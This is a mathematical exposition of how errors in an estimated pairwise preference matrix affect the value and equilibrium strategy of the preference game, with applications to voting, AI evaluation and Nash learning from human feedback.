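# How errors in a preference matrix affect the value of the preference game and its equilibrium strategy

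## Pairwise preferences as a two-player game

A preference matrix is a table of pairwise comparisons whose rows and columns list the same options, such as the candidates in an election or the answers a chatbot might give to one question. The entry in row i and column j, written P_ij, is the probability that a person drawn at random prefers option i to option j. Such tables are common where it is easier to ask people which of two things they prefer than to ask them for a score. Choosing an option from the table can be hard because majorities can form a cycle, in which most people prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. One way to choose is to treat the table as the payoffs of a two-player game and adopt an equilibrium strategy, which is a lottery over the options that no single option beats on average.

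In practice the table is nearly always an estimate, so solving it gives a strategy for a slightly wrong game. The win rate that this strategy guarantees is lower by at most one or two times the largest error in the table, but the strategy itself may have nothing in common with the correct one.

### The table and its units

If a person who is indifferent between two options counts as half a vote for each, then P_ij + P_ji = 1 for every pair, and each option scores 1/2 against itself. This constant-sum condition can fail when the preferences come from a neural network that reads two answers in order and outputs a probability, because its outputs for the two orders may add up to 0.9 or 1.1. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) assume the condition in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and the convenient properties of the preference game all depend on it.

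Two common measures of how far i is ahead of j are the lead, P_ij − 1/2, and the margin, 2P_ij − 1. The margin is twice the lead, and equals the share of people who prefer i minus the share who prefer j. An option with 60% of the vote has a lead of 0.1 and a margin of 0.2. Voting theorists mostly use margins. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) does too, scoring each comparison +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The choice makes no substantive difference, but readers comparing results across the two conventions have to account for the factor of two. For example, a strategy whose expected margin falls short of zero by at most ε still wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of its comparisons. The worked examples below use leads.

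### The game and its value

Two players each pick an option without knowing the other's pick. If the first picks i and the second picks j, the first receives P_ij and the second receives P_ji. Either may randomise, so a strategy is a probability distribution x over the options. Its win rate against option j is the average of P_ij over i, weighted by x_i. The worst-case win rate of x is the lowest of these win rates over all j. An opponent who randomises cannot lower it further, because an average is never smaller than the smallest value averaged.

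John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 concerns what each side can secure:

max over x of min over y of xᵀPy = min over y of max over x of xᵀPy.

On the left the first player commits to x and the second responds as harmfully as possible. On the right the second player commits first. The theorem makes the two numbers equal, and their common size is the value of the game. Under the constant-sum condition the value is 1/2, and the proof takes two lines:

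1. Any strategy wins exactly half the time against itself, because x_i x_j P_ij and x_j x_i P_ji add up to x_i x_j.
2. So a second player who copies x keeps the left side at or below 1/2, a first player who copies y keeps the right side at or above 1/2, and the two sides are equal.

When the payoffs are expressed as margins, the same value is zero, as in *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025), a paper on generalised rock-paper-scissors.

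It follows that some strategy wins at least half the time against every option. Dudík and colleagues named such a strategy a von Neumann winner in their work on dueling bandits, a learning problem in which a system such as a search engine improves by showing users two alternatives and observing which one they favour. Social choice theorists had already been studying the same object for decades as the maximal lottery. According to Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Kreweras first considered it in 1965, and Fishburn proposed it independently and in more detail in 1984, after which economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists each rediscovered it or some variant. Kreweras and several of the rediscoverers used only the sign of each margin, so a majority of 51% counted as much as one of 90%. The von Neumann winner coincides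 with the version that uses the margins themselves.

### One option or several

A Condorcet winner is an option with a positive lead over every other option. If one exists, always picking it is the only equilibrium strategy. This strategy wins at least half the time against any other. It also beats any strategy that sometimes picks another option, because that strategy ties when it picks the Condorcet winner and is behind on average when it doesn't.

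*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) gives an example with 900 voters. A third of them rank three options in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 1, 3, 2, and the last third in the order 2, 3, 1. Option 1 has a lead of 1/6 over each rival, so the equilibrium strategy is to pick it with certainty, although 300 voters rank it last. A lead of 1/600 would give the same result, and the comparison between options 2 and 3 does not affect it.

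Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium strategy is generally mixed. Condorcet winners tend to be rarer when there are more alternatives. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters, under a standard spatial model of preferences, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with fifty. With up to thirty alternatives, the equilibrium lotteries included fewer than four on average. The equilibrium is almost always unique. The simplest exception is an exact tie between two alternatives, where every mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

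### Three options in a cycle

The smallest table that forces a mixture has three options, where a beats b by a lead of α, b beats c by β, and c beats a by γ, all three positive. Let the strategy have weights x_a, x_b and x_c. It is a von Neumann winner if its average lead against each option is at least zero:

- against a: γx_c − αx_b ≥ 0
- against b: αx_a − βx_c ≥ 0
- against c: βx_b − γx_a ≥ 0

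The first line gives x_c ≥ (α/γ)x_b. The third gives x_b ≥ (γ/β)x_a, and so x_c ≥ (α/β)x_a. But the second line gives (α/β)x_a ≥ x_c. The chain begins and ends at x_c, which leaves no slack anywhere, and all three inequalities must be equalities. The only solution is

(x_a, x_b, x_c) = (β, γ, α) / (α + β + γ).

Each option's weight is proportional to the lead in the one comparison that does not involve it.

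Take α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.3, which gives this matrix:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **b** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **c** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A player who always picks the same option can guarantee a win rate of at most 0.4, by picking b. The equilibrium mixture puts weight 1/3 on a, 1/2 on b and 1/6 on c, and it wins exactly half the time against each option. Option c has the smallest weight even though its 80% win rate against a is the highest in the table. If a becomes more popular against b, so that α rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the weights become 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Option a loses weight despite its better record, and c gains weight although none of its comparisons have changed.

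Biologists know this effect from species that prey on one another in a circle. The equilibrium share of each species is proportional to the rate at which its prey invades the next species along. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this response as counterintuitive. If a eats more of b, there is less of b to limit c, which preys on a. Brandl and Brandt describe a similar process for voting, using an urn of balls that are each labelled with an option. A random voter draws two balls, decides which option she prefers, and relabels the loser with the winner's name. Occasionally, a random ball is given a random label, so that no option disappears permanently. With enough balls and rare enough random relabelling, the long-run frequencies of the winners come close to a maximal lottery.

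The formula also covers the classic case in which every voter has a consistent ranking and the cycle appears only in the aggregate. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, take three groups with shares s₁, s₂ and s₃, all below one half, and with rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. The leads of a over b, b over c and c over a are then 1/2 − s₂, 1/2 − s₃ and 1/2 − s₁, and the weights on a, b and c are 1 − 2s₃, 1 − 2s₁ and 1 − 2s₂. If the shares are 45%, 35% and 20%, option b is the first choice of 35% of voters but receives a weight of only 0.1, while option c, the first choice of 20%, receives 0.3.

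### Where the tables come from

Voting is the oldest use, and Brandl and colleagues suggest that lotteries suit small repeated decisions, such as where coworkers should have lunch, better than presidential elections. A more recent use is ranking AI systems, including language models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the systems, and computes maximal lotteries from the resulting margins. Part of the attraction is that adding clones of one option doesn't change the weight a maximal lottery gives to the others. Clones can distort Elo, the rating system from chess. In one of the paper's examples, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, but after ten copies of B are added, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. The third use is Nash learning from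 human feedback, which trains a language model towards the equilibrium of a learned preference model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a language model on human comparisons, first fits a reward model that gives every answer a single score, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Single scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with the first work on the game-theoretic alternative, which Munos and colleagues then developed for language models. This approach first fits a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that fits this model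 by maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices. The fit needs the constant-sum condition, or something like it, because otherwise a network that output 1 for every pair in either order would fit the data perfectly. The language model's policy, meaning its distribution over answers, is then trained towards the equilibrium of the game that the preference model defines, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. There are far too many possible answers to write out the whole matrix, so the preference model computes entries as they are needed during training. In Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the starting policy, while in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* it competes against itself.

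Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is a steadier target than the policy that maximises a fitted reward. They describe a population of three types in nearly equal shares whose joint preferences form a cycle. If one type's share drops by a small amount δ and the others grow to make up the difference, the equilibrium moves from equal weights to 1/3 + δ/2, 1/3 + δ/2 and 1/3 − δ. The reward-maximising policy puts all its weight on one option and switches to another when δ changes sign. The example is correct, and the cycle formula reproduces its numbers. But its leads are all about 1/6, so a small δ is far too small to reverse any of them, and the example doesn't show what happens in tables with closer contests.

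The reported results are favourable. Zeng and colleagues cite a text summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues in which a model trained in this way had a win rate of 0.598 against the same model trained with a reward. Pásztor and colleagues found a win rate of 0.607 in a similar comparison, using a small model trained with preferences estimated from about 11,800 human-annotated dialogues. However, a large language model judged the first comparison and a preference model judged the second, so the win rates do not show how often people would have agreed.

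The same gap exists whenever the table is an estimate. An election that counts every ballot gives P itself, but a sample of voters, a finite set of tasks or a trained network gives only an estimate, P̂. Solving the game with P̂ gives a strategy x̂ that no option beats according to P̂, but the people affected by the choice have the preferences in P. How much of the guarantee still holds for them, and how close is x̂ to the strategy x that P would have given?

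## How much the worst-case win rate can fall

If every entry of P̂ is within ε of the matching entry of P, the true win rate of x̂ against any option is at least 1/2 − 2ε. If P̂ also meets the constant-sum condition, the win rate is at least 1/2 − ε. For ε = 0.02, these guarantees are 46% and 48%. They hold for any number of options, even when x̂ shares no option with x. Both follow because an average of errors is never larger than the largest error.

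### The value moves by at most ε

Write w(x, P) for the worst-case win rate of a strategy x on the matrix P. When P̂ replaces P, the win rate of x against option j changes by

Σ_i x_i (P̂_ij − P_ij).

This is an average of entry errors, weighted by x, so it lies between −ε and ε. If none of the win rates of x moves by more than ε, the lowest of them cannot move by more than ε either, and so

|w(x, P̂) − w(x, P)| ≤ ε for every strategy x.

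The value of a game is the highest worst-case win rate that any strategy reaches. The best strategy for P still guarantees at least val(P) − ε on P̂, and the best strategy for P̂ guarantees at least as much as that. Hence val(P̂) ≥ val(P) − ε. The same argument with the matrices swapped gives val(P) ≥ val(P̂) − ε, and together the inequalities give

|val(P) − val(P̂)| ≤ ε.

Mathematicians call this property Lipschitz continuity with constant 1. Tijs and Vrieze (1977), in *Perturbation theory for games in normal form and stochastic games*, give a different proof. Adding ε to every entry of P raises the value by exactly ε. No entry of P̂ is larger than the matching entry of this raised matrix, and lower payoffs cannot help the player who receives them, so val(P̂) is at most val(P) + ε. Subtracting ε from every entry shows in the same way that val(P̂) is at least val(P) − ε. Their theorem covers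 every zero-sum game that has a value and bounded payoffs, including games with infinitely many strategies, so it applies when the options are all the answers a language model could write. Sorin (2021), in *Dynamics in Games*, lists the inequality among the basic properties of matrix games.

The result depends on the game being zero-sum. In *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) also had to solve games in which one player's gain is not the other's loss. They used coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint distributions over both players' picks where neither player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed pick instead. Two games that are not zero-sum can have payoffs within ε of each other but equilibrium values that differ by 1 + ε.

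### From the value to the strategy

The value of P is 1/2 whatever P̂ contains, so the useful quantity is w(x̂, P), the true worst-case win rate of the computed strategy. The two inequalities above give

w(x̂, P) ≥ w(x̂, P̂) − ε = val(P̂) − ε ≥ val(P) − 2ε = 1/2 − 2ε.

One ε bounds the loss from scoring x̂ on the true matrix instead of the learned one. The equality holds because x̂ is optimal for P̂. The other ε is needed because the value of P̂ may be lower than the value of P.

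Under the constant-sum condition this target cannot be lower, because val(P̂) is exactly 1/2 however wrong the entries are. The chain then becomes shorter:

w(x̂, P) ≥ w(x̂, P̂) − ε = 1/2 − ε.

If P̂ fails the condition, there is some choice about which game to solve. In the proof above, the second player tries to minimise the first player's payoff. In self-play, each player may instead try to maximise the win rate that the preference model reports when that player's own answer comes first. An equilibrium of this kind is a strategy x̂ against which no option does better than x̂ itself does. The bound is still 2ε. Let P(j, x̂) stand for the win rate of option j against x̂. Then

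P(j, x̂) ≤ P̂(j, x̂) + ε ≤ P̂(x̂, x̂) + ε ≤ P(x̂, x̂) + 2ε = 1/2 + 2ε,

and x̂ wins at least 1/2 − 2ε of its comparisons with j. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in their games. An equilibrium of one game is an equilibrium of a nearby game to within 2ε, even when the values of the two games are far apart.

### Tables that reach the bounds

Neither bound can be improved without further assumptions. In the constant-sum case with two options, suppose a truly beats b 45% of the time, but the entry in P̂ is 50.1%. The error is 0.051. Option a is a Condorcet winner in the learned table, so x̂ always picks a, and its true worst-case win rate is 0.45. The loss is 0.05, nearly the whole error, and the gap between loss and error shrinks toward zero as the learned win rate approaches 50% from above. In general, if a's true win rate against b is about ε below 50% and its learned win rate is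 just above 50%, the loss is almost exactly ε.

Without the constant-sum condition, let the true rows be (1/2, 1/2 − 2ε) for a and (1/2 + 2ε, 1/2) for b, and let both learned rows be (1/2 + ε, 1/2 − ε). With ε = 0.05 the entries are:

| | True, against a | True, against b | Learned, against a | Learned, against b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| **b** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

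Every learned entry is off by 0.05. The learned rows are identical, so a solver may return either option, and a tiny increase in *a*'s learned row would make *a* the only solution. But *a* actually wins only 40% of the time against *b*, which is 2ε below the 50% that always picking *b* would have guaranteed.

In the learned table, a has a 55% win rate against itself and b has a 45% win rate against itself. Setting these diagonal entries to their correct value of 1/2 would repair this example, but it does not restore the ε bound for larger tables. Suppose that b has n identical copies, each with a true win rate of 1/2 + c against a. Let the learned table put every copy at 1/2 − ε against every other copy, in both orders, and put a at 1/2 − c + ε against each of them. Against an opponent who picks evenly among the copies, each copy has a learned win rate of 1/2 − ε + ε/n, because it meets itself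 once in n times, while a has a learned win rate of 1/2 − c + ε. If c is between ε and 2ε − ε/n, always picking a is therefore the only solution. With ten copies and ε = 0.05, c can be almost 0.095, which leaves a with a true win rate of about 40.5% against each copy, although the whole diagonal is correct.

### Averaging the two orders

A simple correction makes any learned table meet the constant-sum condition. For each pair, ask the preference model for its output in both orders and replace the entry with

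Q_ij = (P̂_ij + 1 − P̂_ji) / 2.

Then Q_ij + Q_ji = 1, and every diagonal entry is 1/2. The correction doesn't increase the uniform error. Because P_ij = 1 − P_ji,

Q_ij − P_ij = ½ [(P̂_ij − P_ij) − (P̂_ji − P_ji)],

which is half the difference between two errors of at most ε, and so is itself at most ε. The strategy computed from Q therefore has the 1/2 − ε guarantee. In the table above, the entry for a against b becomes (0.45 + 1 − 0.55)/2 = 0.45, the entry for b against a becomes 0.55, and the solution is b, with no loss at all.

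Using only one order and setting the mirror entry to one minus the result would also restore the guarantee, but averaging cancels any bias toward a position as well. If a model adds 0.05 to the win probability of whichever answer comes first, both P̂_ij and P̂_ji are too high by 0.05, and Q_ij is exactly right. If it adds 0.05 to the longer answer in either position, the errors in the two orders have opposite signs, and Q_ij is still wrong by 0.05. Averaging requires a second run of the preference model for each pair.

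### Other factors of two

Published bounds on the same quantity can differ by a factor of two or four because they use different units. Dudík and colleagues prove that if every estimated margin is within ε′ of the true margin, the computed strategy has an expected margin of at least −2ε′ against every option. Halving this gives a win rate of at least 1/2 − ε′. Because a margin error of ε′ is a win-rate error of ε′/2, this is the general 2ε bound in other units, although it looks like the stronger bound above. They need the general bound because each observed duel in their scheme fills in one entry of the estimate and leaves its mirror entry at zero. Averaging each margin with the negative of its mirror entry would reduce the 2ε′ in the margin bound to ε′.

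Some authors also use the duality gap of a pair of strategies, which is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. A player's exploitability is the amount that player loses if the opponent switches to the most harmful response. When both players use x̂, each exploitability is 1/2 − w(x̂, P), so the gap is twice the shortfall in the worst-case win rate. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves this relation for a regularised preference game, in which the payoff also includes a penalty.

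*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) bounds the duality gap by 5·C_uni(x)·ε(x), where x is a prompt, ε(x) is the preference model's error on that prompt, and C_uni(x) is a multiplier that turns this error into a bound on the error in the win rate between two policies. The constant 5 is unusual. In the proof, a rival policy limited to N sampled answers beats the computed policy with probability at most 1/2 + 2·C_uni(x)·ε(x). The excess over 1/2 comes equally from the preference model's error and from stopping the solver early. Counting both players doubles the excess to 4·C_uni(x)·ε(x), and the remaining C_uni(x)·ε(x) presumably covers rivals that use answers outside the sample.

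Solver error is subtracted only once. If x̂ falls short of the best worst-case win rate on P̂ by δ, the guarantees become 1/2 − ε − δ with the constant-sum condition and 1/2 − 2ε − δ without it. Tijs and Vrieze prove the general version for all zero-sum games with bounded payoffs and a value. Sorin shows that if each player's strategy is within δ of optimal, either player may be able to gain up to 2δ by deviating, because the payoff between the two strategies may be δ away from the value. The gain is not doubled when both players use the same strategy in a constant-sum preference game, because they tie exactly. If ε and δ are both measured in win rates, a duality gap or a shortfall in margins is at most 2ε + 2δ with the constant-sum condition and 4ε + 2δ without it.

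### Which errors matter

The uniform error is a pessimistic summary, since a strategy suffers only from errors in the rows of options that it uses. If P̂ meets the constant-sum condition, then for every option j

Σ_i x̂_i P_ij ≥ Σ_i x̂_i P̂_ij − Σ_i x̂_i |P̂_ij − P_ij| ≥ 1/2 − Σ_i x̂_i |P̂_ij − P_ij|,

and the worst-case win rate falls by at most

max_j Σ_i x̂_i |P̂_ij − P_ij|.

Suppose the learned table is the three-option cycle with leads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so that x̂ puts weights of 1/3 on a, 1/2 on b and 1/6 on c. Suppose its only error is that c truly beats a by 0.4 instead of 0.3. The uniform bound allows the worst-case win rate to fall by 0.1. The finer bound is 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033, because x̂ puts a weight of only 1/3 on a. This is also the actual loss, since the average lead of x̂ against c is (1/2)(0.2) − (1/3)(0.4) = −0.033. If c truly beat a by 0.2 instead, the loss would be 0.017,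 because the harmful error would be in the row of c, which has a weight of 1/6.

The true win rates of x̂ can be lower than estimated only if the table overestimates the options in x̂. But an option is more likely to get a large weight when its win rates are overestimated, so the errors in the rows that x̂ uses are likely to be worse than a random sample of the errors in the table.

### A small average error is not enough

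Suppose that, among 100 options, option a truly beats 98 of its rivals 60% of the time but beats the last one, r, only 10% of the time. The learned table is correct except that it has a beating r 51% of the time. Option a is therefore a Condorcet winner in the learned table, so x̂ picks it with certainty, even though it truly loses to r 90% of the time. The error is 0.41 on that one pair and about 0.00008 when averaged over all 4,950 pairs.

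This mistake would barely change the usual measures of quality. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines the accuracy of a learned reward as the probability that it orders two answers the same way as the target reward, with the prompt and answers drawn from a chosen test distribution. By this measure, with all pairs equally likely, the 100-option table is 99.98% accurate. Even a table with perfect accuracy can lead to a loss. In the three-option cycle, the learned table had the right winner in every comparison, but the strategy still lost 0.033 because one lead was too small.

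Preference models for language models have errors of this kind. The fitting method that Zeng and colleagues describe maximises the joint likelihood of all the recorded choices, so pairs that appear often have a large effect on the fit and pairs that never appear have none. The policy then trains on the model's outputs for answers that the policy generates, which may be unlike the answers in the records. A low loss on held-out records is good evidence that the model is accurate on typical pairs, but the guarantee depends on the largest error among the pairs that matter to x̂.

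A bound on the average error also gives a uniform bound, but a weaker one. If the average error is η and a pair makes up a share μ of the data, the error on that pair is at most η/μ. With 4,950 equally common pairs, guaranteeing a uniform error of 0.02 would require an average error below 0.000004. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* gives a bound that multiplies the error by a constant, and this constant can matter more than the error itself. If it is 20, a model error of 0.01 already allows a duality gap of 1, the largest possible, so the bound rules nothing out.

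Estimating every entry of a very large table to within the same error can take a manageable number of duels if the entries share data. In the problem that Dudík and colleagues study, the options are rules that choose one of K actions after seeing some context, such as a description of a web user. A single duel between two actions gives information about every pair of rules that would have chosen them. The number of duels that guarantees an error of at most ε′ for all pairs of rules grows with K²/ε′² and with the logarithm of the number of rules, so going from a thousand rules to a million less than doubles the data needed. The result is of little direct help with free-form text, because K would then be the number of possible answers, which is far too large.

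### How many comparisons a table needs

For a short list of options, one can estimate each entry separately by asking people to compare each pair many times. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray. If n independent comparisons of one pair produce the estimate, the probability of an error above ε is at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

Ten options make 45 pairs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, here 90 exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

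n = ln(90/0.05) / (2ε²) = 7.50 / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.02, n is about 9,400 comparisons per pair, or roughly 420,000 in total. Setting each mirror entry to one minus the estimate makes the table constant-sum, so with 95% confidence x̂'s true win rate is at least 48% against every option.

The figure is somewhat high. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation lowers it to about 6,600 comparisons per pair. Under Hoeffding's inequality, halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons, while ε = 0.05 needs only about 1,500 per pair. A longer list requires more comparisons mainly because it has more pairs. With 100 options and ε = 0.02, each pair needs about 15,200 comparisons, only 63% more than the original Hoeffding figure, but the total is about 75 million.

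Checking a strategy takes fewer comparisons than estimating the whole table to the same precision. Once x̂ is fixed, one can repeatedly draw options from it and collect fresh comparisons with each of the ten possible opponents. This requires ten estimates instead of 45, and only overestimates matter, so about 6,600 comparisons per opponent, or 66,000 in total, are enough to ensure with 95% confidence that no measured win rate is more than 0.02 too high. If the measured worst-case win rate is 0.49, the true one is then at least 0.47, however inaccurate the table used to compute x̂ was.

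Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) analyse the practice of estimating the preference matrix and solving the estimate as if it were exact in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*. Their setting has d options and k criteria, such as the comfort and speed of a self-driving car, with a separate preference matrix for each criterion. Their solution, the Blackwell winner, is a strategy that keeps its win rates on the criteria as close as possible to a target set, whatever the opponent does. With a single criterion and a target win rate of at least 1/2, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner.

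In the single-criterion case, their first theorem limits the loss to twice the largest entry error. Since they fill in each mirror entry as one minus the estimate, the shorter argument above lowers this limit to the largest error itself. They also show that, when randomly chosen pairs are compared on randomly chosen criteria, keeping the loss to at most ε takes about d²k/ε² comparisons in total, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The total in the Hoeffding calculation grows at the same rate, with the number of pairs being roughly d²/2.

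Bhatia and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in the worst case. For a target of at least 1/2 on every criterion, any method that uses n comparisons has an expected loss of at least a constant times √(d²k/n) on some set of tables. The theorem requires at least four options and at least on the order of d⁴k comparisons. It also requires at least two criteria, so it doesn't cover the von Neumann winner of a single table.

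For a single table, they have a more encouraging result about favourable cases. It assumes that the true equilibrium is unique and uses every option, and that the sample is already large. The required number of comparisons then grows with σ²d²/ε², where σ² is the largest value over opponents j of

Σ_i x_i² P_ij (1 − P_ij).

If x spreads its weight evenly over d options, σ² is at most 1/(4d), and the requirement grows with d instead of d², because the win rate of a mixture averages many independent errors, some of which cancel. A uniform bound does not account for this cancellation. But no errors cancel when x̂ puts all its weight on one option.

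### Errors that more data leave in place

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an estimate is likely to be from the long-run average of the process that produced it. If that average differs from the preferences in P, more comparisons only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Suppose the people affected by a choice prefer a to b 47% of the time, but the annotators like long answers more and choose a, which is longer, 52% of the time. With 9,400 comparisons, the estimate will almost certainly be between 50% and 54%, so x̂ will pick a even though the people affected prefer b more often.

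When such a bias is at most β in every entry, the uniform error is at most β plus the sampling error. With β = 0.05 and a sampling error of 0.02, the guaranteed win rate is 43%, and more data from the same annotators cannot raise it above 45%. The fresh comparisons used to test x̂ are subject to the same bias unless they come from the people whose preferences P describes. Estimating β also requires some comparisons by those people.

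All the bounds also assume that the win rate of a mixture is the average of the win rates of its parts. This holds automatically if each comparison uses one option drawn from the mixture, but it can fail if people experience the mixture as a whole. In a simulated-driving study by Bhatia and colleagues, 50 people compared five driving policies in all ten pairings, and policy C was the von Neumann winner. The ranking was uncertain, because with 50 comparisons per pair, Hoeffding's inequality can only guarantee a uniform error of about 0.24. The researchers then tested a mixture with 65% weight on policy E and 31% on C, drawing a new policy from it every 18 time steps. Of 41 people, 66% preferred the mixed ride to C, although averaging implies that no mixture can beat C if C at least ties with every single policy.

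The one-sided p-value was 0.03, but it was not adjusted for the fact that the study tried two mixtures, and 71% of people preferred C to the other one. The evidence for this mixture is therefore modest. The mechanism is still plausible, because a ride that alternates between driving styles is a new option, and the original table had no row for it.

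## Why the equilibrium strategy can jump

An arbitrarily small change in the preference matrix can replace the equilibrium strategy with one that shares no options with it, even though the win-rate guarantee still holds.

### Two options

Let ℓ be the lead of option a over option b. If ℓ is positive, the only equilibrium strategy is to always pick a, and if ℓ is negative, it is to always pick b. If ℓ = 0, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium strategy.

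Suppose that 49.9% of people prefer a to b, but the learned table has 50.1%. The correct strategy is "always b", but the computed one is "always a". The total variation distance between two strategies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is 0 if the strategies are equal and 1 if they share no option. An error of 0.002 in the table therefore produces a distance of 1, although "always a" still wins 49.9% of the time against b.

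No tie-breaking rule that always returns an exact equilibrium can prevent this. The equilibrium is unique except at ℓ = 0, where the rule can pick a with any probability p. For any positive ℓ, however small, it must pick a with certainty, which is a distance of 1 − p away. For any negative ℓ, it must pick b with certainty, which is a distance of p away. At least one of these distances is 1/2 or more, so the rule is discontinuous whatever p is. A common tie-break takes the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability most evenly. This gives p = 1/2 and replaces one jump of size 1 with two jumps of size 1/2 at the same point. Larger tables have the same problem when a and b both beat every other option, because the equilibria are then the same as if the other options did not exist.

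The discontinuity also means that a program reading the digits of the lead one at a time cannot output a or b while every digit so far is zero. *Infinite Oracle Queries in Type-2 Machines (Extended Abstract)* (2009) mentions work on exactly how discontinuous the problem of finding zero-sum equilibria is, and groups this problem with solving systems of linear inequalities. When two options are almost tied, rounding error may determine which of them an ordinary solver returns.

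A rule can be continuous if it doesn't have to return an exact equilibrium. Random dictatorship, for example, picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. With two options it picks a with probability 1/2 + ℓ, so a small change in the votes makes a small change in the lottery. But in the worst case for two options, when 75% of voters prefer a, the lottery wins only 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 43.75% of the time against a.

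Brandl and colleagues treat random dictatorship and the maximal lottery as opposite extremes among reasonable lotteries over two options. Their main theorem shows that, under some mild background conditions, the maximal lottery is the only rule with two consistency properties. Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates would both choose a lottery, their union chooses it too. Composition-consistency applies to groups of similar options that every voter ranks next to one another. Adding variants to such a group must leave the probabilities of all other options unchanged, and the group must divide its own probability as it would if its members were the only options. Together, the two properties force simple majority rule when there are only two options, and majority rule jumps at 50%. A rule that avoids the jump must therefore give up one of these properties or a background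 condition. Random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency.

### Three close contests

The three-option cycle shows that mixed strategies can jump too. Let all three true leads be 0.02, so that 52% of people prefer a to b, 52% prefer b to c, and 52% prefer c to a. The equilibrium strategy is uniform. Now suppose that the learned leads are (α, β, γ) = (0.03, 0.01, 0.02), with no error larger than 0.01. The cycle formula gives weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a total variation distance of 1/6 from the uniform strategy. The lowest true win rate of these weights is against b:

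1/2 + 0.02 × (1/6 − 1/2) = 0.493.

The guarantee for an error of 0.01 is 0.49.

Suppose instead that the only error is one of 0.021 in the contest between c and a. The learned lead of c over a is then −0.001. Option a narrowly beats both rivals in the learned table, so the computed strategy is "always a", at a distance of 2/3 from the uniform strategy. In truth, a loses to c by 0.02, so this strategy's worst-case win rate is 0.48.

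In the first example, the strategy is sensitive to errors but changes continuously with them. The weights depend only on the ratios of the leads, so an error of 0.01 changes them a lot when the leads are 0.02. If the true leads were 0.2, the same errors would give weights of 0.317, 0.333 and 0.350. With leads of either size, the change in the weights approaches zero as the errors do.

In the second example part of the movement is a true jump. The following table keeps the leads of a over b and b over c at 0.02 and varies only the learned lead of c over a:

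| Learned lead of c over a | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on c | True worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.496 |
| 0.001 | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0.488 | 0.491 |
| −0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 |

As c's learned lead over a shrinks to zero, the weight on b falls smoothly to zero and the weights on a and c rise towards 1/2. Once the lead is negative, all of c's weight moves to a. Even an arbitrarily small change in the lead across zero therefore shifts about 1/2 of the total weight from c to a.

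The true win rate of the computed strategy also drops abruptly, from 0.49 to 0.48. The guarantee from the uniform error limits the total drop but does not make the win rate a continuous function of the learned table.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, ran into this problem with Nash averaging, their method for ranking AI systems. It treats the results of pairwise matches as a game, finds an equilibrium strategy, and scores each system by its average result against that strategy. They want an evaluation method to be unaffected by redundant copies of a system, robust to small changes in the data, and consistent with intuition in simple cases. Where a game has several equilibria, they choose the one with the highest entropy. This equilibrium is unique because any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and an even mixture of two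 different distributions with equal entropy has a higher entropy than either.

Their payoffs are log-odds, log(P_ij / (1 − P_ij)), instead of leads. A log-odds payoff has the same sign as the lead and changes sign when the two options swap places, so the same theory applies, although the weights in a mixture differ slightly.

By their continuity theorem, if the entries of two matrices differ by at most ε, an equilibrium strategy of one is an ε-equilibrium of the other, so neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. The proof is essentially the constant-sum argument for the bound of ε, adapted from a lemma that gives 2ε for general matrices. Because ε is measured in log-odds, keeping the error within ε requires more precise probabilities for lopsided contests. Mistaking 50% for 51% is an error of 0.04, whereas mistaking 98% for 99% is an error of 0.70.

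Balduzzi and colleagues rightly call this continuity property "quite weak". They wanted evaluations that are robust to small changes in the data, but the theorem covers only how well the strategy performs. The strategy's weights can still jump, and so can the scores the method assigns.

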